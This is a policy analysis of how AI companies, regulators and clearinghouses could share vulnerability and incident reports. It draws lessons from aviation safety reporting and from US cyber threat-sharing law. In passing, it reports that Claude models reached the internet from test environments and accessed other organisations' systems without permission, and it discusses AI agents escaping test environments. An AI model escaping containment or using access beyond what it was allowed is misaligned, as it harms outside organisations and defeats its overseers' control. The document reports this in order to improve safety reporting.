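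The clearinghouse exists because AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can sort them. If five companies point similar models at the same program, its maker may receive five reports of one flaw, in different words, along with several reports of flaws that don't exist. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describe a process with roughly these stages:

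1. **Intake.** Gold Eagle receives reports that AI tools have generated, from many industries. Companies can keep sending vulnerabilities they found by traditional methods to VINCE, an older platform for coordinating repairs.
2. **Checking.** Gold Eagle validates the reports and coordinates further scanning, so that participants don't all examine the same software.
3. **Merging.** It combines duplicate reports of the same flaw.
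4. **Ranking.** It decides which flaws need attention first. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a security conference in August that the volume of AI findings calls for "ruthless prioritization".
5. **Disclosure.** It sends selected reports to VINCE, where coordinators, the software's maker and the person who found the flaw can work on a repair together.
6. **Repair.** It passes validated information, in order of priority, to software makers, federal agencies and the operators of affected systems, and coordinates the distribution of patches.

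The first four stages are new. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It built VINCE, which accepts some reports anonymously, and has run it since 2020. The weak point is therefore likely to be the sorting that comes before VINCE. If Gold Eagle ranked the flaw in the hospital program too low, the report might wait while the attackers worked.

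The university's role makes Gold Eagle partly an independent intermediary. The CERT team belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, a research center that the government funds but Carnegie Mellon operates. Such centers must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so businesses can show them sensitive material with less fear of losing an advantage. K&L Gates thinks the choice of such a center was deliberate. It may also have been convenient, since CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure program.

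The institute's independence is limited because it owes full disclosure of its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War. K&L Gates warns that this may conflict with companies' expectations of confidentiality. The firm also asks how the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, will direct work at a center that belongs to another department's program. Banks have a further reason to read the terms carefully, because one of their main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury.

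Those terms were slow to appear. At the end of July, K&L Gates found that the administration had not published

- how a company joins and takes part;
- what confidentiality and data-sharing rules apply to the information it submits;
- how officials decide which flaws to handle first.

CISA then issued guidance on which reports belong in Gold Eagle and which belong in VINCE. It was still unclear in early September how far the reports were legally protected, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggested then that contract terms or a new government policy might provide any protection the law did not. The main law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has let lapse more than once. According to K&L Gates, even when the act is in force, companies can't assume that it covers a report they send through a university's platform.

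In the hospital case, Gold Eagle would be a reasonable place to send the product, version and faulty function. It has no obvious use for the account holders' e-mail addresses or the shared payment card, because nobody needs them to repair the program. Sending them would also put the users at some risk, because Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A Justice Department policy directs prosecutors not to charge security researchers who act in good faith, but any administration can change it, and it doesn't stop a private company from suing.

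Reports of active incidents still go through the existing incident channels, so if the users had already attacked a hospital, Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report it. Gold Eagle is also not well suited to reports of jailbreaks or near misses, because the order limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities. The administration had planned a different organisation for the rest of what AI companies know about threats.

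### The center that was meant to serve AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. That would have made it closer to a government clearinghouse than to a member-run exchange such as Health-ISAC.

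Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reported progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. The AI-ISAC has moved much more slowly. It does not seem to have opened since CISA's inconclusive update in February 2026, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it.

Gold Eagle has taken over one of the jobs that an AI-ISAC might have done, but not the exchange of information about attackers and their methods. The Frontier Model Forum handles part of that exchange, but only for its members. A hospital or a small AI developer has no equivalent place to ask whether others have seen the same suspicious activity. The lack of an AI-ISAC may matter less than it seems, however, if the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were right to favour reporting protocols, which companies can adopt without waiting for the government.

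### The White House Accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the wording, describe four layers of control:

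- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these.

Almost all of this information stays inside the company. The only outsider who sees it is the auditor, who reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to warn a competitor, a government or the maker of a vulnerable product. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. They could discuss incidents at those meetings, but agreeing to meet does not commit them to sharing information. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory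 requirements.

The omission is notable because the signatories had just shown why sharing would help. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A company that learned early how a rival's model had left its test environment could have checked its own environments for the same weakness.

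The accord could still improve what companies share. An auditor examining the monitoring system may find incidents the staff missed, and a board committee that receives regular reports can ask why nobody warned the hospitals. But a company that wants its auditor to pass lessons on to other clients has to allow it in the audit contract, because auditors normally keep what they learn confidential.

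Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA, the agency with the most experience of receiving such reports from companies, had no visible part in it.

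The task force soon went further than the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 16 that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A presidential task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. Until an agency invokes a specific power, reporting to the task force remains legally voluntary, though companies may feel it would be unwise to refuse.

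A company that holds personal data should therefore ask which law the request relies on and, if there is none, send a description without personal data.

Companies also have reason to be careful because of who leads the task force. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, brings cases against companies that break their own privacy promises, and can order companies to file special reports. An account of an incident sent to the task force could therefore reach an FTC official with the power to act on it, and an intelligence chief whose agencies may be interested in the users. Both might have good uses for the information, but a company should get any limits on those uses in writing before it sends anything beyond a technical summary.

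### Splitting a case between recipients

The company in the hospital case can use different structures to share different pieces of information. It can send the description of the flaw to the program's maker, and to Gold Eagle if it wants help reaching the hospitals. It could share the attackers' technique with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, if the agreement's scope allows it. CAISI or the British institute would be a good recipient for the finding that the model can locate flaws in medical software, because either could test whether other companies' models can do the same.

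The account identifiers should go to as few recipients as possible. A bilateral agreement suits this better than the other structures because the company can name the one partner that needs the data, limit how that partner uses them, and ask it to delete them if the users turn out to be legitimate testers. In a member-run exchange or a clearinghouse, the company would have to send that request to every recipient and hope they acted on it.

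The drawback of splitting the case is that no recipient sees all of it. A hospital might receive three versions of the same warning and count them as three separate threats. The company can reduce this risk by putting the same reference number on every notice and naming one contact who knows the whole case.

Choosing who should receive a report of a near miss is harder. Suppose the company discovers that its monitoring software had flagged the accounts three weeks earlier and that an employee dismissed the alert by mistake. Other companies could learn from this, but rivals could also tell customers about it, and a regulator could treat it as evidence of poor controls. An independent intermediary would be the best recipient, but few exist for AI. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, opened a scheme in 2024 that collects incidents involving AI systems and shares anonymised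 data among its contributors. MITRE can remove the company's name from a report, but only a regulator can promise not to ask for the original.

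## How aviation collects safety reports without blame

American aviation has relied on such a promise for half a century. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, has promised not to ask for the report.

The promise not to blame people who report safety problems followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

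The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the agency recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore paid NASA, which has no authority over pilots, to design and run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

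### One report, step by step

In April 2024, an airline pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington got a warning from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The display showed a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw it, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The pilot reported this to ASRS and suggested keeping helicopters over the river farther from arriving airplanes.

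NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and an FAA advisory circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describe what happens to such a report:

1. **Filing.** The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, gives the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the report concerns a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names still in it.
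3. **Alerting.** If someone needs to fix a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can do so, such as an airport or an FAA office.
4. **Calling back.** An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail. Analysts also combine reports of the same event into one record.
5. **Returning the strip.** NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
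6. **Publishing.** Analysts delete any other details that could identify the people involved, label the report by type of event and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

Only reports that the analysts select for closer study reach the database. For the rest, NASA keeps little more than a broad category.

Once NASA has returned the strip, it no longer knows who wrote the report. This protects the pilot better than replacing the name with a code would, because nobody holds a key that a court or a thief could obtain. The FAA said in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had ever occurred under NASA's management. The drawback is that nobody can ask the pilot further questions if the report turns out to matter a year later. NASA also does not verify the reports, as it warns users on *ASRS Database Online*.

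This procedure would suit the employee in the hospital case who dismissed the monitoring alert. Other companies could learn why the alert looked harmless without knowing who misread it.

### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA offers pilots two protections. One is a regulation that forbids the agency to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may hear about the same event from a controller or see it on radar. It can then open a case without the report, and the pilot has to rely on the other protection, a waiver of penalties. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if

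- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The waiver is only a policy, and the circular that contains it states that it lacks the force of law. It still gives pilots a selfish reason to file, because they rarely know within ten days whether anyone else noticed their mistake. The returned strip proves that they filed, and the FAA gets its report promptly. By contrast, voluntary AI channels mostly rely on a company's sense of responsibility or its hope of getting something back from other members.

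A separate FAA programme for airlines and manufacturers is a closer precedent for companies. The FAA (2009) explains that it sees fines as a way to promote compliance and will forgo them to encourage companies to find and correct their own violations. An AI law could do the same. California, for instance, could waive its fines when a developer promptly discloses and fixes an unintended breach of its own safety framework.

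ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has now received over 2.3 million in total. The monthly figure generally exceeds 10,000, though it was 8,846 in February 2026 and 9,881 in April, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) and its anniversary newsletter. Pilots sent about two-thirds of the April reports. NASA issued 52 alerts that month, roughly one for every 190 reports.

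An alert doesn't oblige anyone to act, but after one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Many of the fixes are similarly small and cheap, but hard to think of without hearing from someone who nearly made the mistake.

### Airline programmes and pooled data

Airlines also run reporting programmes, under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), because they can change their own training and procedures, which NASA can't. A committee of representatives from management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report and looks for a remedy. The airline can't discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have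 a parallel programme.

The FAA is involved in ASAP from the start, so pilots depend on it to keep to the rules, whereas in ASRS they depend mainly on the FAA not having the report. Pilots can use both programs, because airlines can forward copies of ASAP reports to NASA.

In flight data monitoring, airlines collect recordings from their aircraft and search them for events such as collision-avoidance alarms, without relying on anyone to report them. The recordings can show how often something happens, including when the crew didn't notice it or preferred not to mention it. They are much worse at showing why it happened. For example, a recording can show that a crew descended too early, but only the crew can explain that the chart was confusing.

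A national programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) combines both kinds of data. MITRE, which also runs the AI incident scheme, receives the airlines' data, removes identifying details and gives participants aggregated results to compare with their own. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can draw on recordings from more than 32 million flights and on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers.

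Airlines would send the FAA much less safety information if journalists, competitors or passengers' lawyers could get it on request. Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations lets the agency withhold voluntarily submitted safety information, including accepted ASAP reports, even from people who ask under freedom of information law. There are exceptions, including for criminal investigations. Another rule stops the FAA from using data from an approved flight data programme to punish an airline or its staff, unless they acted criminally or deliberately.

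ASIAS adds its own restrictions. Even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, may ask only for information related to particular airline accidents. The programme's board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data. These terms probably persuade airlines to take part, but they mean that few outsiders can check whether anyone has overlooked a danger.

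### Europe lets the regulator receive reports

The European Union lets regulators receive safety reports while protecting the people who file them. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff to report listed types of serious event within 72 hours. Airlines and national authorities must also run voluntary reporting systems for anything else that people consider a hazard. Mandatory and voluntary reports receive much the same protections.

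Authorities and companies may use the reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability.

**Protection of reporters.** Employers may not penalise staff for anything they report or anything a colleague reports about them. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or disregarding an obvious and serious risk in a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law takes precedence, so a pilot in a country with aggressive prosecutors has less protection than the regulation appears to offer.

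Each organisation designates a few people to handle reports. They may disclose names to colleagues only when an investigation absolutely requires it, and everyone else receives the reports without names. National databases may not contain individuals' names or addresses.

The European approach has the advantage that the authority able to fix a problem hears about it directly. It also shows that a legislature can restrict how a regulator uses information it already holds. The EU's AI Act contains no equivalent ban on using a company's voluntary report against it. Adding one would encourage candid reports to the AI Office more than any assurance from its staff would, though protecting a large company this way would be harder to justify than protecting an individual pilot.

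### The evidence that reporting improves safety

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several major changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, and the development of collision-avoidance systems. The claims are plausible, but NASA is describing its own programme, and others were working on the same problems. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

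Accident statistics can't establish whether reporting systems prevent crashes, because fatal crashes are so rare. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025 and 15 in 2024, yet deaths among passengers and crew rose from 268 to 420. One large crash can reverse the trend in deaths. Aircraft, training and air traffic control have also changed since 1976, and no country has run a controlled trial of reporting systems.

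The number of reports is no better as a measure of safety, because a rise and a fall can both be interpreted as good news. When the number rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In a programme that the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs for smaller operators, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that the season and safer flying might explain the fall, but also that members might just be reporting less.

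The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) found that its data could show where risk is concentrated, but not how much the risk has changed. AI companies should expect the same limit in the data they share. If a company reports twice as many jailbreaks as it did last year, its model may have become easier to manipulate, or the company may have hired better testers.

### The 2025 Washington collision

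On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was on a published route that passed under the approach. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the maximum permitted altitude would have been about 75 feet below a landing airplane.

Afterwards, the NTSB collected earlier records of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other around the airport:

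| Source | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |
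| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 26 |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses, so they are a poor measure of how much went unreported. Pilots near the airport were often allowed to keep apart by sight, and the radar counts don't show when they were doing so safely. The 85 closest encounters, about 26 a year, are a fairer comparison. That rate is not far from the 18 ASAP reports a year, although nobody has established that these were the same events. The voluntary reports may have captured a fair share of the worst cases, but they did not show how routine it had become for helicopters and airliners to fly near each other.

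Pilots and controllers had reported specific problems: helicopters flying too high, a lack of traffic warnings, one controller doing two jobs and confusion about runway 33. All of these contributed to the collision. The pilot's report of April 2024 was about a different runway, but it described an airliner above a helicopter its crew couldn't see.

Why did nobody act? The NTSB found several reasons, and only some of them concern data.

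The FAA had no agreed definition of "too close". Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time.

Some of the measures were misleading. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners don't give their most urgent alarms close to the ground, where false alarms would be frequent. Partly for this reason, ASIAS could not detect the problem near the runways. The airport had 13.9 of these alarms per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so it looked safer than average by this measure.

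The organisations that needed the data often didn't have it. The airline could see its own pilots' reports and, three to six months late, the pooled results from ASIAS, but not the radar counts. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, so it didn't know how often its crews flew too high. In the 13 months to January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Many helicopter operators never learned that they had set off alarms in airliners, but one that found out changed its procedures.

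The people who did recognise the danger couldn't remove it. After a near miss in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating the route. The FAA did neither, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used "hotspot" for places on the ground.

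Fear also made reporting less likely. A former safety specialist at the control tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their voluntary programme. But controllers were legally required to report many of the events she described, so her account suggests that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports.

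The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported in May 2026 that the FAA was creating new ways to share data on near collisions, but that many of its replies to the board were vague. Congress may require the FAA to act. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills* lists provisions in a House bill for a definition, published totals and notification, while the Senate bill had no equivalent for the definition or the totals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a compromise between the two chambers on December 7, 2026. The compromise is not yet law, but the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that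 a vote was near.

An AI channel could easily avoid some of these failures. Its agreement can specify who must answer each serious warning, set a deadline and require a written reason for any refusal to act. Members can also supplement voluntary reports with automatic counts, such as how many conversations per million trigger a particular safeguard. Companies would have to count the same way to make the figures comparable, but the totals would contain no personal data.

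### Is aviation a fair model for AI?

Many industries have copied ASRS. NASA runs a version for railways and lists healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity among the fields that have built their own. But AI differs from aviation in ways that might make a similar system for AI fail.

**Aviation has shared definitions.** Pilots and controllers learn the same vocabulary, and NASA's analysts label reports from a standard list. AI companies don't agree on when a jailbreak is serious or what counts as a near miss. In the Washington case, however, aviation had no common definition of when two aircraft were too close, and people still wrote useful reports about it. Definitions become essential for counting reports or comparing companies, so AI companies could start with written accounts and develop categories from them.

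The ASRS waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away the licences they need to work. AI engineers don't need a licence and are more likely to fear their employer or a lawsuit, so copying the waiver would achieve little. The airline programmes are a better model, because an AI company can promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they report. Governments can also waive fines for the company itself.

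**Near-miss reports reveal few commercial secrets.** A competing airline gains no commercial advantage from reading about a helicopter that passed under an airliner, but an account of how an AI model escaped its test environment might reveal how the company trains or tests its models. Airlines do regard their flight data as proprietary, but they share it because MITRE shows other participants only combined results. Aviation has no solution for reports that would help an attacker, such as those containing working jailbreaks. A public database like NASA's would have to leave out much of the technical detail in such reports.

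Pilots probably write so many reports partly because they are on board if the next mistake is fatal, whereas AI developers are usually far from any harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because NASA also received 347 reports from controllers and 281 from mechanics in April 2026, and both groups work on the ground. They may report because they would feel responsible for a crash, because the form is simple or because reporting protects them. AI companies can reproduce at least the simple form and the protection.

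Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and their engineers know a good deal about each other's products, which may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. In aviation, one report among nearly 10,000 a month is hard to trace to a particular pilot. But if an intermediary published an account of an AI agent that escaped from a test environment, readers might guess the company within minutes, even if the account didn't name it. The intermediary could wait several months, combine similar cases or describe only the lesson, but each of these makes the report less useful.

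The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. Aviation's protections cover honest mistakes, and NASA hands reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA without removing the names. That makes ASRS a poor model for reporting the users in the hospital case, who may be criminals. Companies that defend computer networks deal with possible criminals every day, and Congress has passed a law to protect them when they share what they know about attackers.

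## How cybersecurity law protects companies that share threat data

Companies were warning each other about attackers long before that law existed. In 1998 President Clinton asked the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and banks opened the first one the following year. An ISAC collects warnings from its members, checks them and passes them on, often without naming the victim.

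The early centers were better at warning their members than at warning anyone else. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000, hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus later reached about a tenth of the world's internet-connected devices. CNAS attributes the group's failure to alert the agencies to the legal risks that discouraged companies from sharing, but it doesn't show that legal concerns held the warning back. The group may simply have had nobody responsible for alerting the government.

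### Labels for onward sharing

A member that receives a warning needs to know whether it may pass the warning on. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | The account holders' e-mail addresses |
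| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A working demonstration of the flaw, for the program's maker |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The version and faulty function, which the maker must pass to hospitals |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The users' technique, for all members of Health-ISAC |
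| Clear | Anyone | The public notice after the repair |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask first. The labels work across borders because they don't depend on any country's law, but for the same reason nobody can enforce them in court unless a contract or statute makes them binding. They also control only who sees the information, not what the recipient does with it. A rival AI company that received the e-mail addresses under a red label could ban those users without breaking the protocol, even if they were testers a hospital had hired. A channel therefore needs limits on how recipients use the information as well as labels.

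### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a company to share a cyber threat indicator with other companies or the government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Those words override American privacy statutes that might otherwise forbid the disclosure, so a great deal depends on what an indicator is. The Act defines it as information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

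- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that probes a network for weaknesses;
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control;
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- the commands an attacker uses to control hijacked computers;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of any stolen information;
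- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it.

The Act gives similar treatment to defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack.

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

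The flaw in the hospital program is clearly a security vulnerability, so the company can share a description of it whoever the users are. It is less clear that the company can share information about the users. If a hospital hired them to test the program, their work is authorised and their account details don't describe a threat. The words "may result" probably protect a company that reasonably but mistakenly suspected an attack, though they would offer less protection if it reported every user who asked about software flaws.

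### The duty to remove personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat, either by reviewing the indicator or by using a technical tool set up to remove it.

The duty to remove personal information applies only to information that the company *knows*, at the time of sharing, to be personal and not directly related to the threat. Personal information that is directly related can stay in. In a fraudulent e-mail designed to steal passwords, for example, the sender's address usually helps others recognise the attack, but the recipients' names usually don't.

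The shared payment card in the hospital case is harder. It is useful evidence that one person controls both accounts. But criminals often pay with stolen cards, so the number may identify a victim who has never used the model. The company can avoid this problem by reporting that the two accounts shared a card and leaving out the number.

### The protections and the Homeland Security route

The Act directs the Department of Homeland Security to run a process through which companies can send indicators to the government by email, web form or an automated connection. Homeland Security then passes them to the other agencies named in the Act, including the Departments of Justice, Defense, Commerce and the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A company therefore cannot use this process to share information with CISA alone.

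The route matters because it affects what protection the company gets:

| Protection against | Sent to another company | Sent through Homeland Security | Sent directly to another federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Publication under freedom of information laws | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory action against the company's lawful activities | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
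| Antitrust claims | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant |

**Lawsuits.** Courts must promptly dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. If a company shares with a federal agency other than Homeland Security, it is protected only when it follows up on an indicator the agency already has or discusses a threat with its own federal regulator. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so a company that sends a jailbreak straight to CAISI probably can't rely on the Act if a user sues over the disclosure. The protection also covers only the sharing itself, so if the hospital's patients came to harm, they could still sue the AI company over its safeguards.

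Federal and state freedom of information laws can't force the government to release a threat indicator that a company shares. The company also keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege when it shares the indicator.

Federal and state agencies may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. Because the ban covers only lawful activities, it is unclear whether it applies when the indicator reveals that the company broke a rule. An agency can also act on the same facts if it learns them from another source. American pilots who report their own mistakes face a similar gap in protection when the FAA hears about the mistake from an air traffic controller.

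**Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate threats. The Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists.

The Act imposes no duty to share, and receiving an indicator doesn't create a duty to warn others or act on it. This should reassure small companies that might otherwise avoid receiving warnings because they lack the staff to read them. The Act also requires private recipients to follow lawful restrictions the sender places on further sharing or use, so a Traffic Light label may carry more legal weight on an indicator than on an ordinary e-mail.

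### The civil liberties objection

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) identifies two main concerns in the 2015 debate: what personal information the program might collect and what the government might do with it. Civil liberties groups feared that companies would hand over customers' communications without a warrant, under a law that set aside the privacy statutes that would normally apply.

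The Act's text partly supports this objection. A company has to remove only what it knows to be personal and unrelated, which gives it a reason not to look closely. The information reaches several agencies, including military and intelligence bodies, and they may use it for purposes beyond network defence, including responding to threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting identity fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Many people would welcome that if the users in the hospital case are criminals, but if they are students, their names could reach prosecutors because an AI company guessed wrong, without a judge having reviewed the guess.

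Official reviews have found few violations. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2018) that the government-wide guidelines met all eight of the Act's provisions on removing personal information. But a later review by inspectors general, covering 2017 and 2018, found that the Defense Department's own policies fell short of the requirements for safeguarding and removing personal information, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Flagged for Problems With Cyber Threat Data Sharing*. For 2023 and 2024, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found no sharing of unrelated personal information, no notices of a failure to remove it and no known harm to anyone's privacy.

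These results are reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the Homeland Security part of the review, the answers about privacy came from CISA's own officials. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified indicators, out of more than 11 million, but they were testing whether CISA had classified and shared them properly. A lack of complaints is hard to interpret because people rarely learn that a company has sent their details to the government. The reviews also examined federal agencies, not what companies send to each other.

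CNAS argues that a decade of practice has done much to resolve the privacy concerns. That is fair for the indicators companies have mostly shared so far, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. But AI companies hold prompts and conversations, which reveal far more about people, so a clean record with technical data doesn't show that the same knowledge standard would work for chat logs.

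### Ten years of automated sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service (AIS) opened in 2016 and is the most visible result of the Act. A participant signs an agreement and sets up a server connected to its security equipment. When the participant submits an indicator, the system hides the sender's identity and sends any possible personal information to a human reviewer. Other participants' machines receive the indicator in real time and can start blocking an attacker without waiting for anyone to read an e-mail.

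DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the annual figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
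| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The fall in 2022 was mostly due to one federal agency, which had shared about nine million indicators but stopped because of what the Inspector General's 2024 audit called "unspecified security concerns" about moving data into AIS. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the number of indicators in the part of the service reserved for federal agencies fell from 9,484,158 in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

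CISA made matters worse by pausing its recruitment outreach in May 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that the agency gave no explanation and that one major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. The auditors tried to interview CISA's senior leaders about the decision but failed.

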